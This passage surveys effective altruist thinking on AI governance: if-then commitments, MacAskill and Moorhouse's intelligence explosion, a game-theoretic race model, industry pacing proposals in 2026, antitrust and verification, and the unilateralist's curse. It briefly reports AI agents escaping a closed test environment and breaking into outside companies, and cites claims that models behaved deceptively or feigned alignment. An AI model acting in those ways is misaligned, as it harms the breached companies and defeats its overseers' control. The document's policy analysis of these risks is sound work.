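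The developer may then release the model only in a form that won't give this kind of help even to a determined user. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, well enough that terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the safety training. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development once a model came near the trigger.

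Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published policies of roughly this kind by the time Karnofsky wrote, and sixteen companies had said they would. He hoped that the voluntary policies would show what worked and that governments could start writing regulations based on them after perhaps two years. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, also from 2024, argues that companies should develop risk management as they develop products, starting early with something imperfect and improving it.

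Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits. He suggested that early commitments include an escape clause letting a company drop its promises if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Karnofsky also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

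Some people who take AI risk very seriously think such commitments come too late. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a LessWrong post, proposed a treaty between states on the same principle, and a reader asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop when you get there". Karnofsky's safety margin is meant to address this risk, but it only works if capabilities improve gradually enough for the tests to give some warning.

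Another LessWrong post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, points to a different weakness. It lists things AI systems might do that developers could have promised in 2020 to treat as triggers for a pause, such as behaving deceptively or pretending to be aligned. It claims that models have since done or nearly done all of them, and concludes that companies should pause now. Developers could reply that people in 2020 lacked the foresight to choose good triggers. Karnofsky himself expected many of the tests and precautions of 2024 to look ill-conceived within a year or two. But a company that may revise its triggers as it learns more can also revise them because they have become inconvenient, and outsiders may not be able to tell which reason it acted on.

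### A century in a decade

Most of this preparation was for AI systems that escape human control or help someone build a weapon. MacAskill came to think it should cover much more. He told 80,000 Hours that he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three or five years, and of an intelligence explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use "AGI preparedness" to mean work on alignment and on the wider consequences of AGI, such as concentrated power or the status of AI systems. They reject the common view that people will either fail to align AI and lose everything, or succeed and leave their other problems to the AI.

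Their argument begins with research. The amount of research humans do grows by about 4% a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so each year developers can run roughly 25 times as many models of the same ability as the year before.

Suppose AI systems one day do as much research as all human researchers combined, with each group contributing one unit. If human research effort keeps growing by 4% a year and AI research effort keeps growing 25-fold a year, the total will rise from 2 units to about 26 in a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably bring a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten.

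They expect uneven progress. Mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly, but drug development and particle physics would have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. The conclusion also depends on AI matching human researchers, and on investment and efficiency continuing to grow until it does.

To show why speed alone would be a problem, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. The United States would drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, thought they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been given only 24 hours to decide. AI might speed up technology, but parliaments and courts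 would still have fixed schedules and people would still need time to think.

The developments that MacAskill and Moorhouse call "grand challenges" include takeover by AI or by the people who control it, new weapons, and a race to claim resources in space. Governments would also have to decide what rights, if any, digital minds should have.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some of these problems can wait, because superintelligent AI could solve them. But others will arrive before anyone has a superintelligent system they can trust. For example, a group might use less advanced AI to seize power. Some problems can also only be solved beforehand. Rival states might agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but a state that has already pulled ahead has much less reason to agree. Slow institutions also take years to reform, so people would have to start before the reforms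 were needed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, removing rules that needlessly prevent governments from using advanced AI, and starting to design laws for digital minds and property in space. To guard against seizures of power, Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* recommends that AI companies check their systems for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers.

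Ord's point about near-sightedness applies more to some of these ideas than to others. A government that uses several suppliers is safer in many scenarios. Laws for digital minds are more speculative, because nobody yet knows what such minds would be like or whether they would be conscious.

In March 2026 Forethought turned the programme into a list of projects that people could start straight away, ordered roughly by how excited it was about them. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, also published as *Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness*, begins with an independent organisation to test the character of AI systems, such as whether they are honest about evidence and refuse requests when they should. The organisation would compare each system's behaviour with its developer's published rules and suggest improvements to the rules. The next project is to automate "macrostrategy",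 the study of which large-scale choices matter most for humanity's future, beginning with benchmarks for how well AI systems do it.

### A "third way" for the movement

In October 2025 MacAskill proposed that effective altruism make it one of its main purposes to help the transition to a world with AGI go well, while continuing its existing work. He called this a "third way", an alternative to two views he saw among members. Some treated effective altruism as a legacy movement that would fade away as AI safety grew, and others wanted to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

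He suggested rough shares of effort for subjects outside the familiar causes of global health, animal welfare, AI safety and biosecurity:

- 30% or more of the movement's teaching material
- about 15% of members working mainly on these subjects for now, rising to 30% or more
- at least half of members considering a move into them within a few years

He also wanted perhaps half of the movement's public discussion online to be about the transition to AGI. His list of subjects included AI character, the welfare of digital minds, coups carried out with AI, and the governance of space.

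He argued that these subjects were far more neglected than technical AI safety, where training programmes were growing quickly and some companies paid new researchers about $1 million a year including shares. He conceded that there were few organisations to join yet, and that most people would have to do something else first and switch later. He compared the situation with AI takeover and biosecurity around 2014. One member replied that newcomers to such young fields have few mentors and little feedback, so they could easily do harm by pushing a field in a bad direction, as Karnofsky had feared about AI safety.

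Members who are mainly worried about AI takeover had a more basic objection. One, who works at LessWrong's parent organisation, Lightcone, expects humans to lose control of events once superintelligence exists, whether the outcome is good or bad. On this view, work on democracy or AI character is valuable mostly to the extent that it makes a friendly superintelligence more likely. MacAskill had accepted that his case might look weak to anyone who thought takeover very likely.

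Ord thought he had conceded too much. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI takes over, and that even if it does not, there is a 90% chance that people waste most of the future's potential. The chance of a very good future is then 10% of 10%, or 1%. Eliminating either risk raises that to 10%. Halving both risks raises it to 55% of 55%, or about 30%, and would probably be easier than eliminating one.

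MacAskill also tried less symmetrical numbers, with a 90% chance of takeover and other problems that would halve the future's value even without a takeover. Eliminating the risk of takeover would then raise the future's expected value from 5% to 50% of its potential, while halving both problems would raise it to 41%. He still favoured working on both, because halving two problems is probably easier than eliminating one. Someone who expects a friendly superintelligence to solve everything else will reject the assumed loss from other problems in both examples, and then only the risk of takeover matters.

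Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on these subjects, doubted that people could solve some of the new problems in time. For example, protecting AI welfare may require understanding consciousness, which philosophers have tried to do for a very long time. He thought a pause of several decades might be necessary, and feared that people who built careers on quicker solutions would later resist a pause. MacAskill also favoured slowing down, but thought the first few extra months would be the most valuable. He estimated that stretching an intelligence explosion from six months to a year would help at least as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty.

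Other members preferred the movement's older work. One argued that ordinary members cannot judge whether AI safety experts are succeeding and would have to trust their leaders' brilliance, whereas anyone can see that a little spare money helps a person in a poor country. Nick Laing agreed with much of MacAskill's proposal but thought it undervalued people who were already getting things done. He noted that GiveWell had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, and warned against hurrying experienced people into the next cause.

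MacAskill replied that the world would probably change more in the next two decades than in the last two centuries, so he would be surprised if the old priorities were still right. He described his own focus as a plan for about five years. If investment has grown as much as it can and AI still has not surpassed humans within roughly a decade, he expects progress to slow and the wait to be much longer.

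## Cooperation between AI developers and between states

Developers who are racing each other have less time to prepare. A company that delays a model for more safety tests may lose customers, staff and investors to one that does not, so each has a reason to test less than it would without rivals. Writers in and near effective altruism call this pressure "race dynamics" and treat racing itself as a cause of danger, because it can push even careful people into risks that none of them wants. The EA Forum's article *AI race* adds that a race between governments could make the world less stable and a war between great powers more likely.

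### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this argument into a mathematical model. They published it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed and where Ord also worked. In the model, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
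- The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so a team can improve its chances by cutting safety.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds.

The variable e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The variable µ is the importance of capability. When µ is small, the teams are about equally capable, and dropping precautions is the easiest way to get ahead.

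Suppose two teams are bitter rivals (e = 1), µ is 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both took every precaution, there would be no disaster and each would have an even chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that lowered its safety level by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by 0.01. The added risk would lower its expected payoff by only 0.005, because its own precautions matter only if it wins. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until their safety levels reach 0.5, where the added risk of a further cut would cancel out the gain. Each team still has an even chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is now 50% and each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25.

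This end point is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues worked it out for three cases, which differ in what the teams know. In the table, x is a team's own capability, Δ is the gap between the best team and the second best, and k is en − e + 1. A safety level above 1 counts as 1.

| What each team knows | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
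|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only its own capability | x/k | 1 − µn/((n + 1)k) if µ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the leading team | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

As an example of the last case, suppose both teams know that one has a capability of 0.8 and the other 0.5, and that e is 0.5. The gap is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. To win, the other team would have to set its safety level below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30% chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the other team, so it has no reason to try. With a bigger lead, the leader could be more careful. With the same lead but e = 1, the leader would have to cut its safety level to 0.3.

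Putting numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a larger µ. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. With µ = 5 and enmity e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

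Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when nobody knows anything about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader who knows that a rival is close behind. If enmity and µ are both low, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own, as in the third row.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams into joint projects. Teams that trust each other might also agree to take more precautions than the model's equilibrium predicts. But trust often depends on openness, and in the model, openness about capability can increase the danger. The model does not cover openness about precautions. A company that let inspectors check its safety work without revealing how close it was to a breakthrough might gain trust without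 the added danger.

Nobody has measured µ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that the first AI built determines the outcome, so a team that comes second cannot catch up.

### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, looked at the same problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They doubted that AI development has to have a finish line and thought companies might simply race to stay ahead. They also pointed out that being first is not always an advantage, because companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn more about what customers want. If being first matters little, companies have less reason to cut back on safety.

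Drug companies also gain from getting to market quickly, but they don't usually compete by neglecting safety. Askell and colleagues think this is probably because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot tell how safe a complex model is, and many of the people it harms may never have bought it. Regulators also have trouble measuring the risks, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another.

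They describe the result as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful than the rest. They list five conditions that make it easier to solve:

- Companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates loses little if the others do not.
- A company gains little by cheating while the others cooperate.
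- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" proposes four strategies: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research and engineering problems, opening more of the work to outside oversight, and rewarding companies that meet ethical and safety standards. Oversight can partly make up for rivals' lack of trust in each other. Companies could still compete to build better products, as long as they didn't cut safety to do so.

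Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make cooperation harder. Companies that expect to deal with each other for decades can later punish any that cheat. But a company that may soon be far ahead permanently has less reason to worry about its reputation with the others.

### Promises and joint projects

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger. In the race model, this would remove a team just when a close rival is most dangerous. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a competitor was safety-conscious, and would have strong commercial reasons to decide that the competitor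 was not.

Another proposal is the "windfall clause", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute put forward in 2020. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits, such as profits above 1% of the world's economic output. A company that thinks such profits unlikely would expect the promise to cost it little. If the profits did arrive, sharing them would narrow the gap between the winner and everyone else, so there would be less to fight over.

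Other proposals apply the if-then commitment to several companies at once. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes that developers coordinate pauses in response to worrying results on tests for dangerous capabilities. A company that pauses would then have less reason to fear that its rivals will overtake it.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill makes the much more ambitious proposal that a coalition of democracies build AGI together, and eventually superintelligence. His model is Intelsat, the organisation that several countries formed in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies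 to do the work and ban anyone else in their territory from training the most advanced AI.

The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country could switch them all off. The project would split the encrypted model weights between the founders, so that no government could simply take the AI for itself.

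MacAskill mainly wants to avoid a project that the United States controls alone. In an interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he argued that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that a coalition is unlikely to. A monopoly would also let the coalition's project slow down at dangerous moments without fear of losing the lead, and he thinks even a few months' delay could be hugely valuable. But he also wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. That would bring AGI sooner, which he accepts in exchange for more control over the final stages.

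He is not confident in the plan, because he worries that the project would be slow and bureaucratic and might concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. He does not plan to develop the idea further, but he wanted a detailed version to exist in case political opinion suddenly changed. In a related note, Forethought suggests that the first AGI project could turn into a de facto world government, which would be a reason to make the project's rules temporary and give countries outside it a share of the benefits.

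Researchers at MIRI would rather prevent such a project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research until superintelligence could be built safely, but people could keep using today's safe applications. MacAskill's plan would also replace a race with an agreement, but its members would build superintelligence.

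### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

For years these were mostly proposals. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

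On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and says that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, may build AI above a certain level of capability.

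The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to agree immediately on a common pacing framework, in an appeal that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September.

Eight days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had made progress much faster since the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much about their dangers. But he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment.

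His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as banks sometimes do with regulators. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

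Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's first worry, since companies use AI to build better AI before they release anything.

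By then the idea had spread well beyond effective altruism. Amodei was close to the movement early on but now distances himself from it. Altman, Musk and Hassabis run his competitors, and the people who signed the letter did so as employees of AI companies. MacAskill and Forethought belong to the movement, and MIRI comes from the neighbouring rationalist community, but their plans go much further than anything the companies have accepted.

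*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He relies instead on what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers and its rivals copy them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and that its standards are still far too low. If Mowshowitz is right, competition for staff may spread better practices without making any company safe enough.

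### Antitrust law and the leading companies

AI developers who agree with competitors to slow down may be breaking the law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's advice to companies, explains that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, which raises serious problems under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Existing exemptions, including one for joint research, give only partial protection. The firm therefore recommends involving the government, and Congress might have to pass a new exemption.

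Askell and colleagues had anticipated the conflict with antitrust law. The law protects competition because competition usually helps consumers, for example by lowering prices. But a race to cut safety harms the public, so they compare it to pollution. A judge or regulator would still need some way to distinguish an agreement about safety from one that mainly protects profits.

Some critics think AI companies' main motive for cooperating is profit. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they are willing to consider how companies could hold safety talks. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would crush new companies and might hold back open-source models, which could become Anthropic's most serious competition. It also questions whether the evaluators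 would be independent, saying that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR, the testing group Amodei gave as an example, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and his wife is Amodei's sister.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that an unrestrained race for market share is likely to end badly. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of a company that is currently winning and preparing to go public.

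Amodei argues that regulation works better than a private deal because a law also binds companies that don't want to cooperate, and companies that follow it don't need a cartel. In his second essay he also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and says that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from being sued. These are unusual requests for someone seeking protection from competition, but they don't resolve the worry about newcomers, since a small company may find audits and evaluators much harder to afford than Anthropic does.

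This worry has some basis in the proposals that supporters of cooperation have made. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams usually means less risk, and they recommend encouraging groups to merge. MacAskill's project would be a monopoly by design. Anyone who supports such proposals has to accept less competition for the sake of safety and find other ways to restrain the remaining developers.

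### Verification and China

Each side in an agreement needs to know whether the other is keeping it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares pacing AI development with two Cold War agreements. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from far away. It did not ban underground tests, which they could not detect that way. The SALT agreements of the 1970s limited missiles, which satellites could count. Amodei uses SALT as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

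Evaluators inside the company could tell the difference, so this objection is weaker for an agreement between American companies. It is much stronger for one between the United States and China, because neither is likely to give the other's inspectors the same access as an employee to its best laboratories. Scher and colleagues would limit the scale of training, which is easier to check because large runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. But a limit on scale would not cover improvements in software, and Amodei concedes that developers might find ways around limits on inputs.

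The most common objection is that China would not slow down. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who rejected the slowdown and wrote that whoever wins AI wins. Chinese reactions were hostile for the opposite reason. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

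Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. For example, he wants strict controls on exports of advanced chips. MacAskill would use trade to persuade countries to stop training the most advanced models. Those that stopped would get cheap access to the coalition's AI, a share of the project and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that continued would lose all AI-related trade.

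The race model partly supports export controls. If everyone knows who is ahead, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the competitors, so a bigger lead allows more caution. But controls may also make the two countries more hostile. If the controls doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader would be no more careful than before.

The New Indian Express draws a similar conclusion from a newer model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has two players and four possible outcomes: both pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. Amodei seems to expect the last outcome. In the model, the follower stops sprinting if it comes to believe that a catastrophe would be very damaging, but cutting off its chips does not make it stop.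 This suggests that sharing more evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing would help. Statements like Trump's make an agreement less likely, because one is hardest to reach when both sides think the winner takes everything.

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed both steps. A hotline could provide the kind of shared evidence that is beneficial in the Leuven model, but it would not limit what either country may build.

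## Cooperation among altruists and with people who disagree

Rival companies and states find it hard to cooperate partly because each wants to win. Effective altruists mostly want one another to succeed, so they should find it easier. But they can still damage their shared reputation, duplicate each other's work, or take a risk that most of their colleagues would have refused. They also disagree about values, including whether a very large future would be good.

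### Considerateness

*Considering Considerateness* (Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt, 2017) asks how honest, reliable and friendly an altruist should be. In the paper, a person is considerate if other people's wishes noticeably guide how she treats them. The direct benefits of considerateness are usually small. Friendliness, for example, briefly lifts someone's mood. A person trying to save thousands of lives might therefore think she has better uses for her time, or that her charity should hide unfavourable evidence to attract more donations.

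Schubert and Cotton-Barratt reply that the indirect effects are much larger, especially for someone who belongs to a close community:

| | Reputation | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the community | Other members become more or less willing to work with you | Members trust each other more or less |
| Outside it | People judge the whole community by your behaviour | Society may become slightly more or less cooperative |

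A researcher at a charity who exaggerates her results may lose her colleagues' trust, as she would anywhere. Members of the effective altruism community may also start to doubt each other's figures and spend time checking them, and outside donors may become suspicious of similar charities. If she cares about the community's work, all of this sets back her own goals. Effective altruists have another reason to be careful, because many people associate them with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, and expect consequentialists to be callous and break rules.

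The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX showed how one prominent effective altruist can harm the reputation of others. Wiblin (2026) acknowledges this damage in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview, but describes a strong recovery. Effective giving had grown by 40–50% in a year, to about $1.8 billion, and the community by about 20%. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt had warned that a lost reputation could be difficult and costly to rebuild. The recovery suggests that the harm need not be permanent, though nobody knows how large the movement would be without the scandal.

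Schubert and Cotton-Barratt admit that considerateness has drawbacks. Someone who patiently answers trivial questions will get more of them. Drawing attention to a neglected problem may mean sending busy people several emails they would rather not receive. Friendliness towards people who behave badly may encourage them, so Schubert and Cotton-Barratt would sometimes withdraw it. They would stay honest even then, because dishonesty makes everyone trust you less.

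Some of the benefits of being considerate may take decades to arrive, so considerateness is worth less to people who think the next few years matter most, as many who expect AGI soon do. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt call their conclusions tentative, but they suspect that effective altruists should be much more honest than ordinary morality requires, for example by volunteering the main arguments against their own views.

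### Single-player thinking

80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* warns against "single-player" thinking, or choosing the best action on the assumption that nobody else will respond to it. This assumption is reasonable for a donor in a field where everyone else gives out of emotional attachment, but it leads to mistakes within a community that shares information and goals.

For example, suppose a research institute needs another $100,000. If one donor doesn't give it, others probably will eventually, so her gift achieves less than it would if the institute had no other source of money. But her gift also lets the other donors fund something else and the institute's leaders spend less time raising money. She should therefore consider what the other donors would do with the money she frees up.

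The same applies to careers. In *How can we best work together as a community*, Todd describes running 80,000 Hours while a man called Matt earned money and became one of its largest early donors. If both had earned money, the organisation would not have existed, and if both had worked there, it would have struggled to raise funds. Critics have often said that effective altruism overlooks what people can achieve only as groups. In a piece also called *Doing good together*, Hilary Greaves replies that altruists need to coordinate, but can do so without treating groups as agents in their own right.

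80,000 Hours also recommends compromise. Imagine that you value option A at 10 units and option B at 11, while others in the community value A at 30 and B at 10. If you choose A, you lose one unit and they gain 20, so they could easily give you something you care about in return. 80,000 Hours suggests choosing A even without a bargain, because it earns goodwill and because their strong preference is evidence that you have underestimated A.

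People could exploit such generosity. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or cheat. The winner, "tit for tat", began by cooperating and then copied its opponent's last move. 80,000 Hours therefore advises members to stop helping those who repeatedly take without giving, perhaps for one month at first, then two, then four. It concedes that nobody knows how well the tournaments represent real life.

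### The unilateralist's curse

Some risks arise even when nobody cheats. Suppose ten research groups independently discover a cheap way to remove the safeguards from AI models that anyone can download. Publishing the method would help developers build better safeguards, but it would also help people misuse the models. Suppose publication would do more harm than good, but each group has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking the opposite.

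Each group has a 95% chance of judging correctly. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. So the chance that at least one group publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 groups it would be 64%. In general, if N people can each take a harmful step and each has a probability p of misjudging it, the chance that someone takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

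Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Their historical examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, but Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

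Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. One is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But they may not know who else has made the discovery, and a group that explains the method to ask for advice starts to spread it. The groups may also still disagree after talking.

Alternatively, each group could be more cautious on its own, by asking how good publication would look if every other group had decided against it, because its own decision matters only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be in a simple case, where the true value of an action and each person's error both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A person acting alone should go ahead if her estimate is above 0. With four people, each should act only if her estimate is above 1. If the true value is −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 reduces the chance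 that any of the four acts from about 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, the chance falls only from almost 100% to 94%.

The third remedy is to act as the group decides, even if one disagrees. The group might follow a law, a custom or a vote. Some scientific journals, for example, agreed to screen papers that could help someone make biological weapons. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following year agreed on guidelines. AI researchers can post findings online without a journal, so screening by journals alone would not be enough.

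If the ten groups voted and needed six votes to publish, the chance of a wrong decision would be less than 1 in 300,000. But this also assumes that their errors are independent. If all ten relied on the same argument, learned from the same people, they could all be wrong at once 5% of the time, and voting would not reduce that risk.

It is also unclear who should vote. A vote among the discoverers would favour publication because it would exclude groups that thought such research too dangerous to start. A vote among the companies building advanced AI would similarly exclude everyone who had refused to build it and the billions of people it would affect.

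80,000 Hours says that effective altruists have made this mistake, and advises them to follow the median view on risky actions. It also suggests avoiding anything that "a significant number of others think are harmful". The second rule is stricter because it lets a minority block an action, even a good one. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block an action. If each of the ten groups could veto a valuable safety warning, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the warning would be blocked about 40% of the time. An agreement to slow AI development has the same weakness if it needs every company's consent.

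The main objection is that deference can silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did harm. They also suggest that scholars in earlier centuries may have been too obedient, so that the curse moved them closer to the right balance, whereas scientists today win prizes for originality.

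They also suggest that Ellsberg might have counted the views of outsiders, many of whom would have supported him. The same reasoning could justify an employee who reveals that an AI company is hiding dangerous test results. But it gives a would-be leaker a lot of freedom to choose whose views count. Some members complain that the movement already discourages dissent, and a general habit of deferring to colleagues would make that worse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that someone who has allowed for her own fallibility may still be right to act alone, and that people are wrong to treat the curse as a problem for all agents.

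### Moral trade

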